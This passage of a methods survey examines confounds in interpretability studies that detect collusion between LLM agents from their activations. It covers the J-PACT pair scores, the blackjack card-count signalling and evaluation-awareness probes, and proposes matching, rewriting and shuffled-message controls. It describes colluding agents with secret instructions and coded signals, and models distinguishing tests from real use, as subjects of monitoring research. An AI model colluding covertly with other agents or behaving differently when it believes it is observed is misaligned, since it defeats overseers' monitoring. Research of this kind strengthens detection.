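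The system prompt is the most direct remaining explanation. An instruction to invent details and keep a relationship secret could put words such as "mislead" and "hidden" in the readout even if the partner contributed nothing. The remorse words include "apologize" and its Chinese equivalent, which models often use when they refuse a request. These words may therefore show that some of the 51 colluders were close to refusing their instructions, rather than anything about the collusion.

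The word lists probably exaggerate the gap too. The researchers chose words that appeared unusually often in the colluders' readouts, then counted how many of the same colluders had those words in their readouts. Choosing the words on one set of scenarios and testing them on another would give a fairer estimate.

The blackjack results are better evidence of a response to the partner's messages. The colluding receiver's readouts often contained words for the correct card count, while those of the same player with honest instructions rarely did. The words also changed with the count while the receiver's role and general instructions stayed the same, so the system prompt alone cannot explain the variation. However, the researchers again chose the words from the same readouts.

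Another experiment tested whether these representations affected the answer. Exchanging two of the receiver's concept directions made it report 57% of unfavourable counts as favourable, compared with 2% without the exchange. Exchanging random pairs of directions had no such effect. The text stayed the same throughout, so the activations must have influenced the reported count. However, this experiment concerns one model's understanding of a message and does not establish what the detection scores measure.

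### What the pair score cancels

For detection, Molinari and Bettineschi use J-PACT, their method for finding pairs of agents that share more with each other than with the rest. Let $z_{i,c}$ be the share of agent $i$'s decomposed activation that belongs to token direction $c$. J-PACT first calculates how strongly two agents share that direction:

$$g_{ij,c} = \sqrt{z_{i,c}z_{j,c}}.$$

It then works out how strongly the two agents share the direction, on average, with the agents outside the pair. If those are agents $k$ and $l$, the average is

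$$\bar g_{ij,c} = \tfrac14\left(g_{ik,c} + g_{il,c} + g_{jk,c} + g_{jl,c}\right).$$

The pair's result is $\max(0,\ g_{ij,c} - \bar g_{ij,c})$, so a negative difference counts as zero.

If a direction makes up 4% of the activation for all four agents, perhaps because they are all discussing the same transplant, the pair's sharing is 0.04 and the average with the other agents is also 0.04, so the result is zero. If the share is 4% for the pair but only 1% for the other two agents, the pair's sharing is still 0.04, but the average with the others is 0.02, so the result is 0.02.

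J-PACT averages these results over layers and turns, then over the directions that the pair shares unusually strongly. The run's score is the highest score among the six pairs. The table shows how well that score separated collusion runs from control runs.

| Reader or method | Core | Transfer | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-PACT, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.838 | 0.444 | 1.000 |
| J-PACT, Qwen3-32B | 0.984 | 0.556 | 1.000 |
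| J-PACT, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.992 | 0.528 | 0.962 |
| J-PACT, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.871 | 0.546 | 1.000 |
| J-PACT, mean | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| NARCBench probes, mean | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| Word baseline, mean | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |

For these tests, all four models processed NARCBench's released transcripts instead of generating their own, so none was taking part in a live exchange when the researchers recorded its activations. Rose and colleagues did not run Llama-3.3-70B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so at least these two must have processed text by another model. The method worked well for both on the core tier, which rules out the possibility that it works only when a model processes its own writing.

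The subtraction removes effects that all four agents share equally, such as the effect of the topic or a common transcript. Molinari and Bettineschi also report that when J-PACT flagged a core run, the highest-scoring pair was either the colluding pair or the two honest agents in 99% of cases. A pair picked at random would be one of these 33% of the time. They argue that a confound affecting the whole run would not divide the agents this way, which is a good reason to doubt explanations such as a longer transcript.

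System prompts, however, also separate the colluders from the honest agents. In a collusion run, the two colluders have one kind of instruction and the two honest agents have another, while in a control run all four have honest instructions. J-PACT could therefore find the right division even if the public discussion had no effect, either because the colluders share instructions or because the honest agents do. Any private messages in the colluders' contexts would create the same division.

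The agents' own public messages could also be a confound, because J-PACT uses activations from the end of each message. If two colluders both write guarded replies, their activations could share token directions that the honest agents' activations lack, as in the cosine example.

The word baseline, which scores how closely an agent's activations match 18 collusion-related words, perfectly separated the colluding blackjack runs from the honest ones for every model. However, the colluding players' system prompts list several of those words, including "signal", "scheme" and "decode", as words to avoid, while the honest players' prompts don't contain them. The baseline may have detected an effect of collusion or only traces of those words. Giving two honest agents harmless instructions of their own would help to separate these explanations.

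### Shrinking dimensions in group discussions

The remaining study looks for change over rounds instead of a difference between collusion and control. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which groups of two, three or five models gave short thematic labels to online comments. The models proposed initial labels, then revised them over one to five rounds while seeing summaries of earlier turns.

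The researchers converted the labels into sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from finished text, and estimated how many dimensions the vectors effectively filled. They did not record the activations of the models in the discussion. They chose the method partly because earlier work had applied the same kind of measure to hidden states, but a change in the embeddings does not establish a change in the hidden states.

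The estimate uses the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second nearest, $r_2$. For points spread evenly through $d$ dimensions, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}.$$

The median ratio is therefore $2^{1/d}$, or about 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.15 in five. Larger ratios indicate fewer dimensions.

The estimated dimension fell over the rounds in groups of three and five models, with the largest drop between the initial labels and the first exchange, but remained fairly stable in groups of two. Word overlap between the models' labels generally increased over the rounds. Parfenova and colleagues interpret the falling dimension as a sign that the group's range of meanings had narrowed.

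The external embedding model computes each vector from the label alone, so the same label gets the same vector in the first round and the last. A longer conversation can therefore change the measurement only by changing what the models write. This rules out a direct effect of conversation length, which would affect a study of activations. The discussions also use the same set of 500 comments, so a shift to different topics is unlikely to explain the decline.

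Wording and length could still explain much of the drop in dimensionality. Labels that share stock phrases or become shorter may fill fewer dimensions even if the models' understanding of the comments has not changed. The largest drop also comes when the task changes from proposing a label to revising one with other models' summaries in the prompt. The new prompt could change the labels' style even if the summaries did not influence their content.

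DeepSeek-R1's output format may also explain the difference between group sizes. The two-model groups contained Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, while the larger groups also included DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning text the researchers deliberately left in its outputs. If some of that text entered the embeddings, the larger groups could have behaved differently because of it, rather than because they had more members.

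Convergence between models seems to have contributed to the decline, because in the three-model groups the estimate from all the labels pooled together fell steadily, while the estimates for individual models did not. Pooling counts differences between models as well as differences within each one, so the pooled labels can fill fewer dimensions as the models begin to write alike.

The shared wording is a mediator, and part of the interaction effect, if the models write alike because they have read each other's labels, but it is a confounder if each model would have settled on the same phrases while revising alone. The comparison between rounds cannot distinguish these cases, because every model that revised its labels had also seen the group's messages.

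## Matching messages on length, style and perplexity

Matching means comparing only messages or runs from different conditions that are alike on chosen properties. In the bias formula, this brings $\Delta$, the difference between conditions in a text property, close to zero, so the error $\beta\Delta$ is small even if the activations respond strongly to that property.

Statisticians developed matching for research where they cannot assign people to groups at random, and Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018), in *Matching with Text Data*, set out how to apply it to documents. For recorded activations, the procedure would be:

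1. Choose the unit, either a message or a whole run.
2. Measure the surface properties of each unit.
3. Define a distance between units and a maximum gap.
4. Pair units from different conditions that fall within the gap, and set the rest aside.
5. Check that the paired units are balanced on every measured property.
6. Compare the activations.

If the balance is poor, researchers change the distance or the gap and pair the units again. *Statistical matching for conservation science* advises finishing this stage before analysing any outcomes, because researchers could otherwise choose the matching that gives the result they want.

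### Messages or runs

The unit of matching should be whatever receives a score. Rose and colleagues compute one score per run, so a matched version of their comparison would pair runs. A study of how a reader model responds to individual messages could pair messages, which gives many more candidates for each match.

Messages from the same run are not independent. If 50 runs have 10 messages each and scores within a run correlate at 0.5, the 500 messages carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. The activations for a message also depend on everything before it in the context. Matched messages should therefore come from the same round and follow contexts of similar length, or the earlier text could cause a difference in activations that the matching was supposed to remove.

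There are fewer runs to match than messages. NARCBench has 36 usable collusion runs in its core tier and one control run per scenario, so each collusion run has only one possible match within its scenario. Because models write these conversations, researchers could generate more by running each control scenario 20 times, then keep the run closest to the collusion run in length and predictability.

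### Measuring the properties

| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens under the reader's tokenizer |
| Predictability | Mean and standard deviation of surprisal per token under the reader |
| Formatting | Bullets, headings, bold marks and line breaks per 100 tokens |
| Style | Word length, sentence length, variation in sentence length, function words and known stock phrases |

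Word count is a poor substitute for token count, because the model reading the message computes one set of activations per token and different tokenizers split the same word differently.

Mean surprisal, the logarithm of perplexity, is usually the better quantity to match because a few odd messages affect it much less. If a condition has 100 messages, each with a perplexity of 20, changing one message's perplexity to 200 raises the condition's mean perplexity by 9% but its mean surprisal by less than 1%.

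The standard deviation matters because surprisal can vary much more from token to token in one message than in another with the same mean. In the JSON record described earlier, where order numbers make up a quarter of the tokens, the mean is 1.74 nats and the standard deviation is 2.98. A message in which every token has a surprisal of 1.74 nats has the same perplexity but a standard deviation of zero.

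*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) measures variation in sentence length by dividing the standard deviation of the sentence lengths by their mean. Sentences of 5, 10 and 15 words give 0.5, and three sentences of 10 words give zero. The paper compares Reddit posts by writers who are probably autistic with posts from Reddit in general. The two groups were nearly equal in perplexity and in variation in sentence length, but the general posts were much longer on average, so groups matched on perplexity can still differ in length.

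If researchers record activations at the last token of a message, they should also match messages on that token or at least on its type. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of probes on individual tokens, matches control tokens on frequency, length in characters, type and whether they begin with a space, but relaxes these criteria when no token meets them. This preserves the sample size but allows poorer matches, so researchers should report how often they do it.

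### Surprisal with and without the conversation

Researchers have to decide what text to give the reader before the message they are scoring. They can use the actual conversation or the same neutral prompt for every message, such as "The following is a message from a discussion".

Scoring a message in context measures how predictable it was to its reader, but the score also reflects the reader's instructions. Suppose a message supporting Patient B has a mean surprisal of 2.5 nats under the neutral prompt. In context, its mean surprisal might be 1.2 nats for a colluder told to support Patient B and 1.8 for an honest agent. Matching on the in-context scores would pair this message, as read by the colluder, with a different and inherently more predictable message read by an honest agent, so the matching itself would create a difference in the text.

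Mozer and colleagues also warn that the properties used for matching must be suitably separate from the outcome. The reading model's in-context surprisal isn't separate when the outcome is that model's last-layer activations, because the model computes surprisal from them. Matching on surprisal could therefore remove part of the effect under study.

Neutral scoring avoids both problems, but it doesn't account for text that the conversation makes predictable, such as a repeated order number. Two messages with equal neutral scores can therefore differ in how predictable they are to the model reading them.

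Researchers therefore need both scores. They can match messages on the neutral score, report how far the in-context scores still differ, and then repeat the analysis with both scores matched. If a pattern appears in both analyses, average predictability is unlikely to explain it. If the pattern disappears only when the in-context scores are also matched, the result is ambiguous, because predictability in context may be a mediator.

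### Distance and maximum gap

With several properties, researchers need one number for how far apart two messages are. The Mahalanobis distance standardises each property and allows for correlations between them:

$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{(z_i - z_j)^\top R^{-1}(z_i - z_j)}.$$

Here $z_i$ lists the standardised properties of message $i$, and $R$ contains their correlations. Suppose one message exceeds another by one standard deviation in both length and number of line breaks. The distance between them is 1.41 if we ignore correlation, but 1.03 if we account for a correlation of 0.9 between the two properties, because the extra length mostly explains the extra line breaks.

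Another option is to match on the propensity score, the probability that a unit belongs to the condition of interest given its measured properties. Researchers estimate it with logistic regression and pair units with similar scores. Austin (2010), in *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching*, simulated datasets of 10,000 people to find a good caliper, the maximum gap allowed within a pair. He recommends 0.2 standard deviations of the log odds of the propensity score, which removed at least 98% of the bias in the unmatched comparison. A narrower caliper gives more similar pairs but fewer of them, which makes the estimate noisier.

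The 98% applies to simulations in which the analyst had measured every relevant property. Nobody has that assurance with text.

Two different messages can also have the same propensity score. A long message without bullets and a short one full of them might each have a 60% chance of coming from a colluder. Mozer and colleagues point out that, for similar reasons, matching on propensity scores can pair documents that aren't comparable. Comparing scores only between messages from the same scenario, role and round removes the worst mismatches.

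### Checking balance

The usual check is the standardised mean difference, which expresses the gap between two conditions in units of their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar z_1 - \bar z_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}},$$

where $\bar z_1$ and $\bar z_0$ are the means of a property in the two conditions and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are its standard deviations. For the GPT-2 perplexities of the human and machine texts in the M4 sample, this gives

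$$d = \frac{40.0 - 30.2}{\sqrt{(19.3^2 + 12.2^2)/2}} = \frac{9.8}{16.1} \approx 0.61.$$

A common target is a difference below 0.1. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, notes that researchers have not agreed on a threshold and that the right one probably depends on how strongly the property predicts the outcome. For a score that correlates at 0.8 with predictability, a difference of 0.1 in predictability would produce an AUROC of about 0.52 even with no interaction effect. That is negligible for one property, but small imbalances in several properties can add up.

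In small samples, matched groups often still differ by chance. In hospital data, Austin found that 100 well-matched pairs could still differ by up to about 0.23 on one measure. A chance imbalance distorts the comparison in that sample as much as a systematic one, so researchers should correct for any remaining imbalance or collect more runs.

Bias can also remain when the means are equal. In one of Austin's simulations, the treatment had no effect, but two properties and their product influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Matching that ignored the product balanced each property to within 0.04 but left a difference of 0.45 in the product. The estimated effect was 0.35, compared with 0.02 when the matching included the product. Similarly, agent messages in two conditions could have the same average length and the same average number of bullets, but the bullets could be in the long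 messages in only one condition.

The variance ratio is a warning sign in such cases. It was 0.65 for each property in the faulty matching and 1.02 in the correct one.

Significance tests are a poor way to check balance because a p-value doesn't measure how large the differences are. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) trains probes to recognise how cognitively demanding a question is. It concludes that question length was approximately balanced across levels of demand because a test gave $p = 0.053$, barely above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The paper's comparison with simple text classifiers, which did substantially worse than the probes, is better evidence that surface features don't fully explain the probes' performance.

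*A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* explains that matching makes the problem with significance tests worse, because discarding data reduces the test's power. Suppose two conditions have 200 messages each and differ in length by 0.3 standard deviations, which gives $p \approx 0.003$. Randomly discarding three quarters of the messages in each condition leaves the difference about the same but raises the p-value to about 0.14. The review examined 894 medical papers, and significance tests were the most common check in the papers that reported any.

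### Comparing the activations

Once the balance is acceptable, researchers subtract one message's score from the other's in each pair and average the differences. To judge whether the average could be due to chance, they can randomly swap the condition labels within pairs many times and recompute the average each time. The number of these permutations limits how small the p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* uses 20 permutations for its controls, so their smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

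If the score comes from a probe, researchers should both train and test the probe on matched data. A probe trained on unmatched runs may learn to detect length and then fail on matched runs, even if the activations also contain a sign of the interaction. Both members of a matched pair should go in the same split, either training or test.

Suppose a score is 0.8 for every predictable message and 0.4 for every unpredictable one, and the interaction has no effect on it. The collusion condition has 80 predictable and 20 unpredictable messages, and the control condition has 30 and 70.

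| | Predictable messages | Unpredictable messages | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion, all messages | 80 | 20 | 0.72 |
| Control, all messages | 30 | 70 | 0.52 |
| Collusion, matched | 30 | 20 | 0.64 |
| Control, matched | 30 | 20 | 0.64 |

Before matching, the gap is 0.20, and the score separates the conditions with an AUROC of 0.75. Matching can form 30 pairs of predictable messages and 20 pairs of unpredictable ones. Across these 50 pairs, the gap is zero and the AUROC is 0.50.

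The matching leaves out half of the 200 messages, which matters when collusion has a real effect that varies between messages. Suppose colluding raises the score by 0.05 for predictable messages and by 0.15 for unpredictable ones. The average effect is then 0.09 in the matched pairs, 0.07 across all the collusion messages and 0.12 for messages with the same mix as the control condition. Each average is correct for a different set of messages, so a study should specify which set its estimate covers. Researchers can also keep all 200 messages by measuring the gap between conditions separately for predictable and unpredictable messages, then weighting the two results by the mix they care about.

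### Too little overlap

Matching works only where both conditions contain similar messages. If predictability is normally distributed with the same spread in both conditions and the means differ by 0.6 standard deviations, at most about 76% of messages can be paired with an equally predictable message from the other condition. The limit falls to 45% at 1.5 standard deviations and 13% at 3.

*Propensity score analysis using the freely available user-friendly software EZR (Easy R)* works through a medical dataset with groups of 32 and 42 patients. Matching with a standard limit on the gap between propensity scores kept only 19 pairs, and the groups still differed by more than 0.10 on sex and disease. A multi-agent study with a few dozen runs could easily lose many of them to matching and still have unbalanced groups.

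Matching on more properties makes matches harder to find. Suppose a random candidate has a 50% chance of being close enough on any one property, and the properties are independent. With 10 properties, a candidate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being close enough on all of them, so a message with 100 candidates has about a 9% chance of having a match. Mozer and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the quality and the number of matches, although many of the methods they tested did badly on both.

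Some data cannot be usefully matched. In the peer reviews that Dugan and colleagues studied, surface features alone perfectly separated human from machine writing, so hardly any human review would have a machine-written counterpart that matched it on all those features. Researchers cannot use activations from such data to learn what would happen if the surface features were equal.

### Style that nobody measured

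Messages matched on the measured properties may still differ in others. A stock phrase such as GPT-5.2's "not verifiable as stated" barely affects length or average surprisal, but it can identify the writer. Researchers who know of such a phrase can match messages on how often it appears. Habits of phrasing that are spread throughout a writer's text are harder to list in advance.

*Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (2025) steers language models along axes built with brain data and repeats its tests with controls matched on perplexity. The main effect persisted, which counts against perplexity as the explanation. But matching on perplexity did not fully match style, since in two models the steered text still differed strongly from the controls in its balance of function words (such as "of" and "the") and content words.

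To test for remaining differences, researchers can train a classifier to identify the condition from the text of the matched messages alone. If it scores near 0.5 on new pairs, the matching has probably removed the differences that such a classifier can find. A high score means that the text still reveals the condition. The difference could be in style or content, so researchers need to check what the classifier uses.

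People can also check the matches by reading the pairs. Mozer and colleagues had human readers judge pairs from more than 100 matching methods, and they recommend such checks when keywords cannot capture the property that matters. Readers would quickly spot a joke paired with a legal notice, but they are less likely to spot a small difference in punctuation, which a probe can use.

### Misleading matches on perplexity

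If people's messages are usually less predictable than models' messages, the two groups overlap where human messages are more predictable than usual and model messages are less predictable than usual. Suppose the means differ by 1.5 standard deviations. A human message halfway between the means is more predictable than 77% of human messages, and a model message at the same point is less predictable than 77% of model messages. The human message may be a stock reply like "Thanks, I'll get back to you tomorrow", and the model message may be full of rare names or mistakes.

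These pairs have equal perplexity but differ in content and quality. Their activations could differ because one text is boilerplate and the other is strange, and a lack of difference might not hold for typical messages. In the RAID benchmark, machine-written poems and human recipes had the same average perplexity under GPT-Neo, so matching on that alone could pair them.

Matching messages within the same task and round prevents the crudest of these errors. But ordinary human and model messages still differ, so the results apply only to the unusual messages in the overlap between the two groups.

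### Rewriting as matching by construction

Researchers can also create matching texts instead of searching for them, by rewriting each text to change one property and keep the rest the same. Every text then has a match, which solves the overlap problem if the rewriting works.

*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) pairs each emotional scene with a neutral version that has the same characters, objects, setting and sentence structure and about the same number of words. In one scene, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, and the neutral version replaces the betrayal with something routine. *AIPsy-Affect* argues that any internal representation distinguishing the two versions must in principle track emotion, because emotion is the only systematic difference. But a betrayal may be harder to predict than a routine event, so the argument depends on checking surprisal in the finished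 pairs.

### Format and evaluation awareness

Rewriting prompts exposed a confound in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Benchmark questions look different from users' prompts, with numbered options and fixed layouts. Earlier studies trained probes to distinguish the two and took the probes' success as evidence of evaluation awareness, but the probes could have been detecting these differences in format.

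Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context by using four sets of prompts:

- questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K
- the first messages of real users' conversations with a chatbot
- those users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions by the model DeepSeek-V3
- opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue

The median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the users' messages. To match the lengths, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of user messages for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts in each set. She then recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token.

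One probe was trained only on benchmark questions and users' messages. A second probe was trained on all four sets, so that both contexts appeared in both formats (paired training). The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Intended context | Standard training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
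| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

After standard training, the probe classified 94.5% of the reformatted user messages as evaluation and none of the MuTual lines. Length cannot explain this result, since the two training sets were matched on length. A formal tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the users' messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in academic language without the benchmark layout.

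DeepSeek-V3 mistakenly included answers in some of its rewrites, which hid part of the effect of format. Before Devbunova removed them, the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

One objection is that a message rewritten as a four-option question may really be a test question, whoever first asked it. If so, the 94.5% partly reflects correct classifications, and the rewriting changed the context as well as the format. The result still shows that the probe's original accuracy was not enough to tell whether it was detecting context or format.

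The 7.2% is weaker evidence. The test prompts came from the same four sets as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sets. Devbunova instead concludes that it learned the underlying concept once format no longer predicted the label. Only the reformatted messages were written by DeepSeek-V3, whose style could mark them as deployment. The MuTual prompts were single opening lines with no test question attached, and it is hard to see what could identify them as evaluation except the collection's style.

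Her results on other data support this doubt. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. A probe that had learned a general concept of evaluation should have recognised at least some of them.

### Sixteen matched pairs

In a study published five months later, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used closely matched training prompts instead. They took 16 pairs from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic, but one indicates a real user and the other an evaluator. Subtracting the average last-token activations for the two kinds of prompt gave a direction at each layer:

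$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\right),$$

where $x_i^+$ is the deployment version and $x_i^-$ the evaluation version.

The direction was tested on 100 user prompts from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and the test was repeated with ten samples. In all six models, which ranged from 7 to 49 billion parameters, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions scored about 0.5.

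Unlike Devbunova's first probe, this one could not have learned to associate evaluation with a benchmark layout. However, only the training pairs were matched. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat and MASK differ in topic, style and length, but argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs.

That is a good reason to expect less bias, but a direction can respond to properties that never varied in its training data. The activations for a long prompt may lie further along $v_\ell$ than those for a short one. The random directions do not rule this out. A direction fitted to 16 pairs that differ only in length or formality would be a more demanding control.

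The results also varied by layer and benchmark. The AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, and choosing the best layer on the test data somewhat inflates the scores. For Nemotron, the largest model, averaging over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers. The direction still separated the two sets, but with the opposite sign from the one found on the benchmarks GSM8K and TruthfulQA. A stable marker of evaluation shouldn't reverse between benchmarks, but a difference in style or topic could.

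Steering supports a link between the direction and the concept of evaluation. When the researchers pushed activations towards the evaluation side, the models spoke more often about being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rating of such statements rose by about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. But the training pairs differ in words about evaluation, so the direction may partly represent those words, and adding it could lead the model to use them.

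Devbunova's reformatted prompts test whether a probe relies on format, and the 16 pairs make it less likely to learn to do so. A multi-agent study could use both designs by training its probe on matched runs and then testing it on honest messages with the same layout and length as the colluders' messages. Both evaluation-awareness studies concern single models that read isolated prompts, so they demonstrate the methods and the risk but don't measure the size of the problem in conversations between agents.

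### Rewriting both conditions

A model that rewrites a text leaves traces of its own style in it, so rewriting the messages in only one condition adds a new difference between the conditions. In Devbunova's design, having DeepSeek-V3 reword the other three sets without changing their format would have put its style in all four.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured this problem for reward models, which score responses and help train language models. They wanted to know how much an attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, changes the score. They had GPT-4o rewrite each text to reverse the attribute, but it also corrected typos and altered other features without being asked. So they had it rewrite the text again to restore the attribute, and compared the two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with the original.

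In one test, typos were added to film reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should have almost no effect on the reward.

| Version of one review | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, because neither has typos. Across the dataset, the error from a single rewrite grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

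The same calculation could use a probe's score in place of the reward. For a message $y$ that has an attribute such as an insistent tone, the estimated effect of the attribute is

$$S\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - S\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is the message rewritten without the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ restores it. The reader would process each version in the same context. The average of these differences estimates $\beta$ in the bias formula directly. If an insistent tone raises the score by 0.5 standard deviations and occurs in 70% of collusion messages and 30% of control messages, it contributes $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ standard deviations to the observed gap.

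Reber and colleagues show that double rewriting gives unbiased estimates under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on which way it changes the attribute, and their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's effect. A rewriter that shortens messages when it makes them calmer, but not when it makes them more insistent, would violate the first assumption. The second may also fail, because activations come from a nonlinear network.

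To compare two whole conditions, researchers could have one model rewrite every message in both conditions with the same instructions, such as to write plain paragraphs of about 80 words. They would then feed the rewritten conversations to the reader and check the balance again, since the rewriter may keep more of the original wording in one condition than in the other.

Asking a model to make its messages sound human does not reliably match them to human ones. The Mistral-7B rewrites described earlier were still easy to detect, and Creanga and Dinu found that only 13.1% of the verbs remained after three rounds. Their measure counts a synonym as a change, so the rewrites probably preserved the meaning better than the verbs. But replacing most of the verbs may still alter an offer or a threat, or erase a code like the one in the blackjack task.

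## Controls that do not depend on matching

Matching fails when the conditions contain few similar messages, and it cannot balance a property that nobody measured. Researchers can instead change what the reader model receives, or correct its recorded scores afterwards. Anyone with a saved conversation can change the input by editing the text and running the reader model on it again.

### Messages from another run

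In a shuffled-partner control, the reader gets messages that the same generator wrote in the same round of another run. They keep the generator's style but do not answer anything this reader said. The procedure is:

1. Run each scenario several times in each condition and save the conversations.
2. Pick a reader and a round, and keep the reader's context up to the partner's message.
3. Replace that message with the one that the same role wrote in the same round of another run.
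4. Process the edited context and record the activations at the same point as before.
5. Compare the conditions twice, once with the original messages and once with the swapped ones.

Suppose collusion runs score 1.2 standard deviations above control runs with the original messages and 0.9 above with swapped messages. Three quarters of the difference then remains even though the partner's messages no longer respond to the reader. This remaining difference could come from the style of the colluders' messages, the reader's own secret instructions, or arguments that colluders make in every run. Swapping the messages shows that the pattern does not depend on this particular exchange, but it does not identify the cause.

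A pattern that disappears when messages are swapped is also hard to interpret, because a message that ignores the conversation is less predictable than a real reply. If swapping makes messages 1.4 standard deviations less predictable, a score that correlates at 0.8 with predictability falls by about 1.1 standard deviations, even if the interaction has no effect on it.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that even irrelevant messages can affect models' choices. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played repeated two-player games and exchanged one sentence before each move. When the researchers later replaced the partner's messages with unrelated filler text, all four models' choices became less steady than with no messages.

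Swapping messages in both conditions helps to separate the effect of incoherence from the effect of interaction. In the first example, the average score might fall by 1.4 in collusion runs and by 1.1 in control runs. Incoherence could explain the shared fall of 1.1, leaving 0.3 that depends on real replies. This assumes that swapping disrupts both conditions equally, which may not be true if colluders follow a fixed plan whatever the others say.

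The choice of replacement message also matters, because in a binary vote a message from another run will often support the same option and may still fit the discussion. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a stricter swap for agents that exchange vectors instead of words. On a set of multiple-choice questions, each replacement had to come from a question with a different answer. Other controls replaced the message with zeros, random numbers of similar average and spread, or the receiver's own message. These help distinguish an effect of the content from an effect of receiving any message.

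In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed a message or shuffled its tokens. Shuffling keeps the length and vocabulary but destroys the layout and word order, so it probably adds far more surprisal than a swap between runs. They recorded the reader's activations at fixed tokens after the message, so the token at the recording point was the same in every version.

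Copying the activations from the original run into the run without the original message reproduced over 96% of the changes in answer that the message had caused on one question-answering dataset. Activation changes from a different message reproduced 41% of those changes in Gemma-3-4B and 55% in Qwen3-4B. Most of the effect in Gemma was therefore specific to the message. Some of the overlap may be chance, since a different message can happen to favour the same answer.

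### Pseudo-pairs in brain research

Neuroscientists face a similar problem in hyperscanning, which records two or more people's brains at once to look for synchrony between them. To check whether the synchrony comes from the interaction, they form pseudo-pairs by combining recordings of people who did not interact with each other.

Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, used pseudo-pairs to test the synchrony measures themselves. He took EEG recordings from ten people who had each looked at photographs of faces, alone and at separate times. Pairing each person with every other gave 45 pseudo-pairs, each with 784 combinations of one electrode from each person. He then compared synchrony before and after a face appeared.

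One popular measure, the phase-locking value, found a very large number of increases. It measures how constant the difference between two rhythms' phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ stays over $T$ time points:

$$\text{PLV} = \frac{1}{T}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{i(\phi_t - \psi_t)}\right|.$$

Two unconnected brains that both produce a steady rhythm of 10 cycles per second score 1 on the measure, which is the maximum. If one runs at 10 and the other at 10.5, they still score 0.62 over the roughly one-second windows Burgess used. Seeing a face affected how regular everyone's brain rhythms were, so the measure rose between people who had no contact.

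Burgess points out that the recordings really had become more alike, so these findings were not due to chance. Stricter significance tests would not have removed them. The same is true of similarity between two agents whose activations both drift as their contexts grow.

In *Having a chat and then watching a movie* (De Felice, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), 27 pairs watched a cartoon side by side, talked for about 20 minutes about other things, and then watched another episode. Real pairs showed more synchrony in two brain regions than pseudo-pairs, whose members had watched the same cartoon at different times.

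But the real pairs were also friends, partners or flatmates, and earlier work had found that socially close people respond to films more similarly even when they watch alone. A second result avoids much of this problem. In one region, synchrony rose more from before to after the conversation in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs. De Felice and colleagues did not correct either result for multiple comparisons.

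Good pseudo-pairs keep as much as possible the same as in real pairs. *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers* reports a study of four-person groups that used 47 pseudo-groups. All members of a pseudo-group shared a native language, and no two people appeared together more than once. For language models, the equivalent would be to keep the scenario, role, round and model the same.

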